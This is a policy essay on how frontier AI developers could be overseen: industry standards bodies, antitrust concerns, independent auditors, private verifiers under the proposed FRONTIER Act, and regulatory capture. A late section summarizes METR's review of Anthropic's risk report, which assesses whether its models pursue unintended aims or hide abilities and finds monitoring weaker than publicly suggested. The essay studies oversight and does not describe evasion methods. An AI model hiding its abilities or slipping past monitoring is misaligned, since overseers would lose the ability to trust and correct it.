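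The opposing argument is that lawmakers set the legal minimum at the level companies had already chosen. Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, and a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can violate. No law prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training. California requires a company to publish such a change and its reasons, but not to get permission. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that developers partly control. Someone has to decide which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and companies don't have to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that officials could at least see who made each one.

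Evidence from inside technology companies gives some support to the worry. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics. The interviewees had little authority over products, but could get changes made by presenting an issue as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. Concerns that fit neither description tended not to lead to changes. So a law can give safety staff influence over the issues it covers, while making other issues easier to ignore. The interviews provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, which may worry executives more than other ethical questions do.

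The laws probably raised standards at the least careful developers and changed little at the most careful. They lack the second step of Braithwaite's scheme, in which an official can read a company's rules and send them back. With that power, a government could start from company practice without having to accept it unchanged. The official would still need some idea of what a good framework looks like, and most of the people who have one currently work for the developers.

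### A standards body modeled on FINRA

Developers could also write standards for one another. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organization, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. On September 15, OpenAI said that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. At that point, the companies hadn't agreed on how it would work.

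FINRA is a form of enforced self-regulation for a whole industry. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

The great advantage of involving industry is that more firms get inspected. Braithwaite reports that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, inspected 45% of its members in 1968. The next year, the SEC inspected only 5.5% of the dealers who weren't members.

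Its record on misconduct is much weaker. In the 1990s, two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police its members, and the dealers paid about $1 billion to settle an investor lawsuit. The association then separated its regulatory arm from its market business.

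FINRA was formed by a merger and took over in 2007. An internal review soon found that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, before the merger, and hadn't stopped it. The SEC, the public regulator, had suspected Stanford since 1997 and hadn't stopped the fraud either.

A broader study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offense, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. These figures show that FINRA leaves many repeat offenders in business, but not that it fails, because nobody knows how advisers would have behaved without it. The researchers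 could do this study only because FINRA publishes disciplinary records, a practice an AI body should copy.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm funds or dominates it. A body that three AI companies fund and staff would depend much more on each of them. The nuclear industry's safety institute is a closer comparison in size, but a powerful government regulator backed it.

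### Competitors and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these companies and would benefit from lighter rules. However, it signed the EU code, which suggests that it objects to who writes the standards.

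Companies have abused private standards before. In 1980, a fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Many local governments turned the association's code into law, so the vote shut the plastic pipes out of much of the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies from antitrust law.

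Antitrust law therefore gives smaller developers some protection, but it may also discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together. Federal agencies used to publish guidelines on what competitors could do together, but withdrew them in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked the government for guidance specifically on safety work.

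The legal risk depends on what the companies do. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, or sharing reports of near misses doesn't obviously raise prices or reduce choice. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is much harder to defend. The risk of setting up a body that tests models before release is somewhere in between, since a failed test could keep a rival's product off the market.

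The companies disagree about whether they need the antitrust waiver Amodei has requested. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thinks they don't, according to the Greek trade publication Infocom. Felstead suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing, or regulators could issue new guidance. Either would be safer for competition than a general exemption, because it could cover testing and incident reports without letting companies agree on prices or release dates.

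Government supervision would help with both problems. Courts have given securities self-regulators considerable protection from antitrust suits because the SEC oversees them. A small developer that failed a test unfairly could also appeal to the supervising agency. But supervision costs money. The SEC has a budget of more than $2 billion, enough to oversee an organization as large as FINRA. A body with the "substantial" funding that Hassabis wants would be much larger than CAISI.

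## Outside auditors and delegated inspection

People who disagree about most of AI regulation often agree on using outside auditors. The American government employs too few experts to examine every frontier developer itself, and the public has little reason to trust a company's report on its own safety. Supporters of collaboration may hope that engineers will be frank with an auditor who can't fine them, while supporters of an adversarial approach may want the auditor to collect evidence for a regulator with the power to impose fines.

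Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a developer might want outside evaluators. Some information that bears on a model's safety would help criminals or competitors, so the company won't publish it. An evaluator can study it in confidence and tell the public what conclusions it supports. But this works only if the evaluator is willing to report bad news about the company that gave it access. Aviation has the best-known example of what can happen when inspectors depend on the company they inspect.

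### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing selected them, paid them and decided on their promotions. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

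The MAX was an update of an older airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and only if two kinds of measurement indicated it was needed. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. Boeing also left the software dependent on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

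Much of this information never reached the FAA officials who needed it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, and congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

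In 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed that they should describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. Three years later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed knew only about the original, weaker version. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator sessions.

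On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots fought the software for several minutes before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the MAX keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

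In its final report, published in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee blamed mistaken engineering assumptions, pressure to keep up with Airbus, concealment by Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee also said that the employees who represented the FAA had a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor, for example on how to protect the rudder cables from engine debris. An employee who raised a problem might therefore have found nobody willing to act on it.

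The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and not everybody blamed delegation itself. That January, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department had concluded that the FAA's delegation system was appropriate and effective. Congress kept the system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and it can fine a manufacturer that interferes with them. Before it delegates certification of a critical new feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

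In 2024, an expert panel required by the new law found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence these employees' pay and risk of layoff.

### Truthful auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor's staff don't work for the company they audit, but their firm may want the company's business next year. In Gujarat, where Duflo and her colleagues tested extra government inspections, the most polluting kinds of factories have to hire private auditors, who measure a plant's emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Under the normal system, each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the price, which was often too low to cover an honest audit.

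The same economists published an experiment on these auditors in 2013. It covered 473 plants over two years, and about half of them, chosen at random, got a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditor, a practice called back-checking.
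- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often made them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

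Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the dishonesty came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few bad firms. The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, but each seems to address a different problem. Random assignment stops a plant from replacing an honest auditor with a lenient one. Central payment stops it from bargaining the fee down until no auditor can afford to do the work. Back-checks are meant to deter auditors from inventing numbers without visiting the plant, which neither of the other changes would prevent. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

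An AI audit would be harder to back-check than a chimney reading, which a second engineer should be able to reproduce closely, because competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. A second team could still confirm that the auditor ran the tests it described and left out nothing important.

### Private regulators for hire

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private firms a much larger role than checking measurements. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in how AI is regulated. They think governments lack the technical skill to turn goals into detailed requirements for AI. Industry standards bodies have that skill, they argue, but end up making value judgments that belong to elected governments, such as how much risk to accept in return for useful products.

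Under one proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of them. The private regulators compete, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a license from each.

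Companies may choose whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the regulators' results. That should work for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. It works less well for catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one could both have a perfect record until the first disaster.

How the government pays these private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model in *Both Eyes Open* to compare two methods. Under a "bounty" scheme, the government pays a private regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Under a "vigilant" scheme, the government pays unless the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have detected.

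In the model, bounties pay regulators only for catching unsafe companies, which ends up discouraging them from investing in good tests. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how careful to be. If it is good enough, they behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses the money it spent on tests. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. Vigilant payments reward the regulator for deterring unsafe behavior as well as for catching it.

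The arithmetic is simple. Let the extra cost of good testing be 1, and let g be the government's payment for each company regulated. A good regulator that deters every company loses 1 under the bounty scheme but earns g − 1 under the vigilant one. A careless regulator saves the cost, but its companies cut corners, and it loses its payment if the government finds out. Suppose the government finds out with probability d, an addition that isn't in the paper. The careless regulator then expects to earn (1 − d)g, so good testing is the better choice only if

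g > 1/d.

Private regulators can extend a government's expertise but can't replace it. If the government discovers one missed problem in four, it has to pay more than four times the extra cost of good testing. A government with no expertise of its own will discover almost no missed problems, so no affordable payment will work. Bova and colleagues also warn that vigilant incentives depend on a government that can monitor the market itself.

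These results come from a model with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, not from real ones. Frontier AI has far fewer of both, so a verifier that loses one client might lose a large part of its income.

### The FRONTIER Act

The closest thing to a regulatory market in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

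| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
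| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past three years | Retain a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models become much cheaper to build, the law would not cover them unless Congress amended it. The definition of an incident is broader than California's, though. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, even if nobody got hurt.

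**Audits and verifiers.** The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while the verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's conduct are good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This standard leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment, because a verifier who expects enormous benefits from AI could approve enormous risks.

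The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get it softened first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the proposed fixes are adequate. A bad report wouldn't block a release by itself, and the bill leaves the question of when a developer must make the fixes to later regulations.

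The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out. This is close to a vigilant incentive, but the penalty is heavier because the verifier loses all future business rather than one fee. If only two or three verifiers exist, however, the department may hesitate to revoke a license.

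The bill also weakens the incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so even grossly careless verifiers would be protected. Without some protection, few firms might take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But lawsuits can also reveal what an auditor missed.

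The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. In return, developers would get a hearing within weeks, and no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

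**Preemption.** States could no longer impose their own rules on developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. This would probably override the core of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. General laws would still apply, so California could probably have brought its suit against OpenAI anyway. A June draft blocked state laws for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call, but the July text has no end date.

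Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one testing method into law, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument. They are right that a test written into a statute would soon be obsolete. But the developer would choose and pay its own verifier from among the licensed firms, which is the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and lets it order a new assessment to check an earlier one. The department could use these powers to assign verifiers or back-check them, but it would not have to.

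The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics complained of the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Anthropic drafted its own variation, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges this version stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than no law, given how much state law it would displace.

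Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed instead that the government review models itself. This would avoid auditors who depend on their clients, but it requires experts whom the government has so far failed to hire and keep. The two proposals are partly compatible, because a government able to review models would also be the best judge of private verifiers.

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

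### The auditors in the White House accord

Each signatory of the September accord is supposed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The accord sets no qualifications for the auditor and doesn't settle who should choose it, so in practice the companies will. Compared with the other two arrangements, it lacks almost everything that might keep an auditor honest:

| | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act verifiers | White House accord |
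|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor?** | Random assignment | The developer, from licensed firms | Not specified |
| **Who pays?** | A central fund | The developer | Not specified |
| **Who checks the auditor's work?** | Independent engineers | The Commerce Department, if it wants to | Nobody |
| **What does a bad audit cost the auditor?** | Part of its pay | Its license | Nothing, beyond its reputation |

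The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. A diligent board could use them well, but the 737 MAX case suggests that information about a flaw can stay inside a company for years when reporting it would delay a product.

The companies could fix much of this without a statute. They could pay into a common fund, let a neutral body assign auditors and rotate them among the six signatories, and have a second team repeat some of each auditor's tests. A company that is confident in its safety work would lose little by agreeing.

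So far, developers have negotiated their own terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and created three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it, although Anthropic can remove specific information.

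Only METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has the top tier of access. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data or the design of the models. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people will miss things, but the American government has no one inside any developer.

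### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR is more independent than most auditors. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has also criticized Anthropic, finding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

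Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight parts that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. It argues, for instance, that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage from known misbehavior. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the new employee-like access.

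Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable of the worst things, rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

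An outsider reading only the published report could not have learned this. But the reviewers couldn't establish that the models were safe, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. They could point out weak steps in the argument but couldn't look for evidence Anthropic had overlooked or omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR reports changing some of the wording in response to the company's comments, but none of the conclusions.

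METR had much more information for its next two publications, which appeared on November 5. It had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a conclusion that a company has an obvious reason to avoid reaching about itself.

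The wider access made the findings more informative but harder to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster too, and so increase the danger that worried METR.

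His argument is a good reason to keep such evidence from the public, but not from the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Department officials could read a verifier's full report, examine the material behind it and decide whether the developer had redacted too much. METR can tell readers that Anthropic removed something important, but it can't show the evidence to a regulator unless Anthropic agrees.

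## Regulatory capture

A regulator that can see a developer's evidence must also be willing to act on it, and a regulator captured by the industry may not be. Critics often cite capture as a danger of collaboration, but many of the best-known accusations of capture concern agencies that were supposed to be independent of the industries they regulated.

### How an industry gains influence

Stigler's 1971 theory explains why companies have more reason than their customers to try to influence regulation. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and gives the $200 million to five companies, each company gains $40 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying. A customer who spends an afternoon fighting the rule can save only $2 a year, and would save it anyway if others got the rule overturned. Stigler expected industries to use this advantage mainly to keep out competitors.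 He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, hadn't let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

The same logic can produce rules that are too weak. A safety rule for frontier AI costs a handful of developers a lot and slightly reduces a risk to everybody else. Developers therefore have more reason to fight it than any one member of the public has to defend it. A scandal can change this for a while, as thalidomide did for drug regulation.

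Companies can also influence officials by controlling what they know. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Some interviewees complained that companies withheld facts about their training data while publicizing their most appealing products. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they have far more of the data and their opponents end up debating on the companies' terms.

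Staff also move between industry and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano, its first head of AI safety, had previously worked at OpenAI. Two interviewees in the 2024 study mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who had criticized the technology industry. He then co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act.

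An official who wants a job in industry might go easy on a future employer, or might be tough to show how valuable their expertise is. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues, who studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcement. A strict ban on moving between government and industry would keep many of the people who understand frontier models out of government.

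Sharing an industry's outlook can influence officials even if they never want a job there. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and argues that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis came to see the world as bankers did. None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulators identified with the AI industry in that way. But in seven interviews, experts worried about the status of AI executives, whom politicians like to be seen with and whose technical opinions carry extra weight. This kind of influence is very hard to detect, since officials who agree with developers may do so because the developers are right.

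Finally, a company can influence which questions officials ask. Experts raised this in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other channel of influence. They cited Anthropic's safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments, which gave lawmakers a ready-made idea of what regulation should contain. If officials spend their time deciding which capability tests a developer should run, they may never consider whether the developer should need permission to train the model.

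### When influence amounts to capture

Most accusations of capture only identify one of these channels. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it. They compare it to a murder case in which the victim quarreled with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason for the police to look into the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

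Scholars' best example of regulatory capture is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He argued that the commission satisfied the public while supervising railroads only in name, and that it would favor the railroads more over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission, but it contains only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the outcome.

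Carpenter and Moss also object to inferring capture from who benefits. After large textile companies met OSHA's cotton dust standard, they stopped asking the government to change it. The economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they liked how the standard kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard might have survived because it was popular, or because American rules are hard to change.

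The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition that requires regulation to be "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show a pattern of departures from it, and show that the industry wanted those departures and did something that could have caused them. A single decision that favors the industry doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a weak rule that officials wrote out of ignorance.

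People disagree about what the public interest requires, and the experts interviewed in 2024 named 14 different goals for AI regulation. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the aims of the statute Congress passed. This works less well for frontier AI, because Congress hasn't passed a statute that says how safe a model must be.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if industry influence makes regulation less useful than it could be, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. The difference matters because people often cite capture as a reason to abolish an agency, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

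### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is a familiar example of regulatory capture. Interior Secretary James Watt set it up in 1982 to collect royalties from offshore oil and gas and to regulate the industry's safety. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, calls this dual role a dangerous conflict of interest, since more drilling meant more revenue. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. About four million barrels of oil escaped over 87 days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017).

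The MMS had relied heavily on the industry's own standards. Many of its rules adopted documents written by the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for oil companies. In 1991, the agency proposed requiring companies to have a system for managing safety risks. The institute offered a voluntary version, and the agency didn't make such systems mandatory until after the spill. The agency had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

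The political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubts that this was capture, though it looks like it. The most notorious reports about the MMS described staff who accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan argued that most of this misconduct happened in the unit that collected revenue, which worked in different places from the safety regulators. He also noted that Congress had watched the agency's revenue collection closely and paid little attention to its safety work.

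Carrigan's first point is only partly convincing. An investigation published in May 2010 found that safety inspectors at a Louisiana office had also accepted gifts, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. But the second point suggests another explanation, that elected politicians wanted the oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post from Middlebury College, argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. The governing statute called for "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil, subject to environmental safeguards, so under Carpenter's test quick permits were partly what the law intended. The 19-year delay over safety management is better evidence of capture, since the industry openly asked for the voluntary approach and got it.

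The regulators in Norway and Britain also work closely with oil companies. Neither tries to write detailed rules for every piece of equipment. Since the early 1990s, a British operator has had to submit a "safety case", a document that identifies what could cause a major accident and shows how the company will prevent it. The operator can't run the installation until the regulator accepts the document. Norway sets broad goals and makes each company responsible for showing that it meets them. Unions and employers there meet regularly with officials to discuss safety.

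The presidential commission on the spill reported that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This rate covers all fatal accidents, few of which are blowouts, so it is only a rough guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators fail because they are close to industry.

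The agency's two missions can't fully explain the failure either. Britain separated safety from oil production after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But Norway kept both jobs in one directorate until 2004, with the safety staff and the oil management staff reporting to different ministries. The Interior Department nevertheless split the MMS into three agencies by October 2011. Carrigan has since argued in a book that giving a regulator a second mission can sometimes be better than separating the two.

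The more important differences seem to be that the European regulators could make companies prove their case, had enough expertise to judge the proof, and heard regularly from workers whose lives depended on it. Even so, Norway's auditor general concluded in 2019 that the country's regulator had sometimes failed to make sure companies fixed violations and had been too slow to use its stronger powers. American testers of frontier AI are short of staff, as the MMS was, and unlike the MMS they cannot refuse a permit.

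### Evidence on AI companies

Most of the experts interviewed in January and February 2024 did not believe the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The United States had hardly any AI rules to capture at the time. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some of their answers. The counts are therefore better evidence of the experts' concerns than of what companies achieved.

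Industry does most of the lobbying on AI. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that it employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and took part in 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all issues, including AI.

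Companies also send written comments when federal agencies ask for views on possible rules. Critics fear that companies could overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this theory with 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests related to AI and found the reverse of what it predicts. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

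Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. But their study counted citations and did not measure influence. A developer may cite nothing and still give officials information that no university could, such as an unpublished test result. Companies can also make their case in private meetings and rely on trade associations for formal arguments. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The paper also reviews earlier research on other subjects, which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have had disproportionate influence on final rules.

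In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) focus more on how companies use safety research. Developers describe their capability tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add these safeguards", but when legislators propose binding rules, developers say the science of testing is too immature. In 2024, for example, Amodei cited the young state of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when writing about California's SB 1047 bill. More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, while binding rules are put off until the science matures.

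The two claims can both be true. A test can be good enough to guide a company that is free to change it next month, but too unreliable for a binding rule, as NHTSA's crash-test dummy was. Yew and Judge say they are arguing only that the safety techniques can also steer regulators toward voluntary standards, not that the techniques fail. Their paper identifies a way for companies to avoid regulation, but it doesn't show that any company funds safety research for that purpose. When a developer calls testing immature, it is useful to check whether the developer also says what evidence would make testing ready for law.

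Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. That description fits what the companies have attempted better than what they have been shown to achieve. Industry did have one clear success in the EU's AI Act. Google asked for open-source software to be excluded, and the final text exempts many open-source systems. But many researchers and small companies also wanted the exemption, so it isn't clear that Google caused it or that it harmed the public.

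The AI industry has also put money into elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

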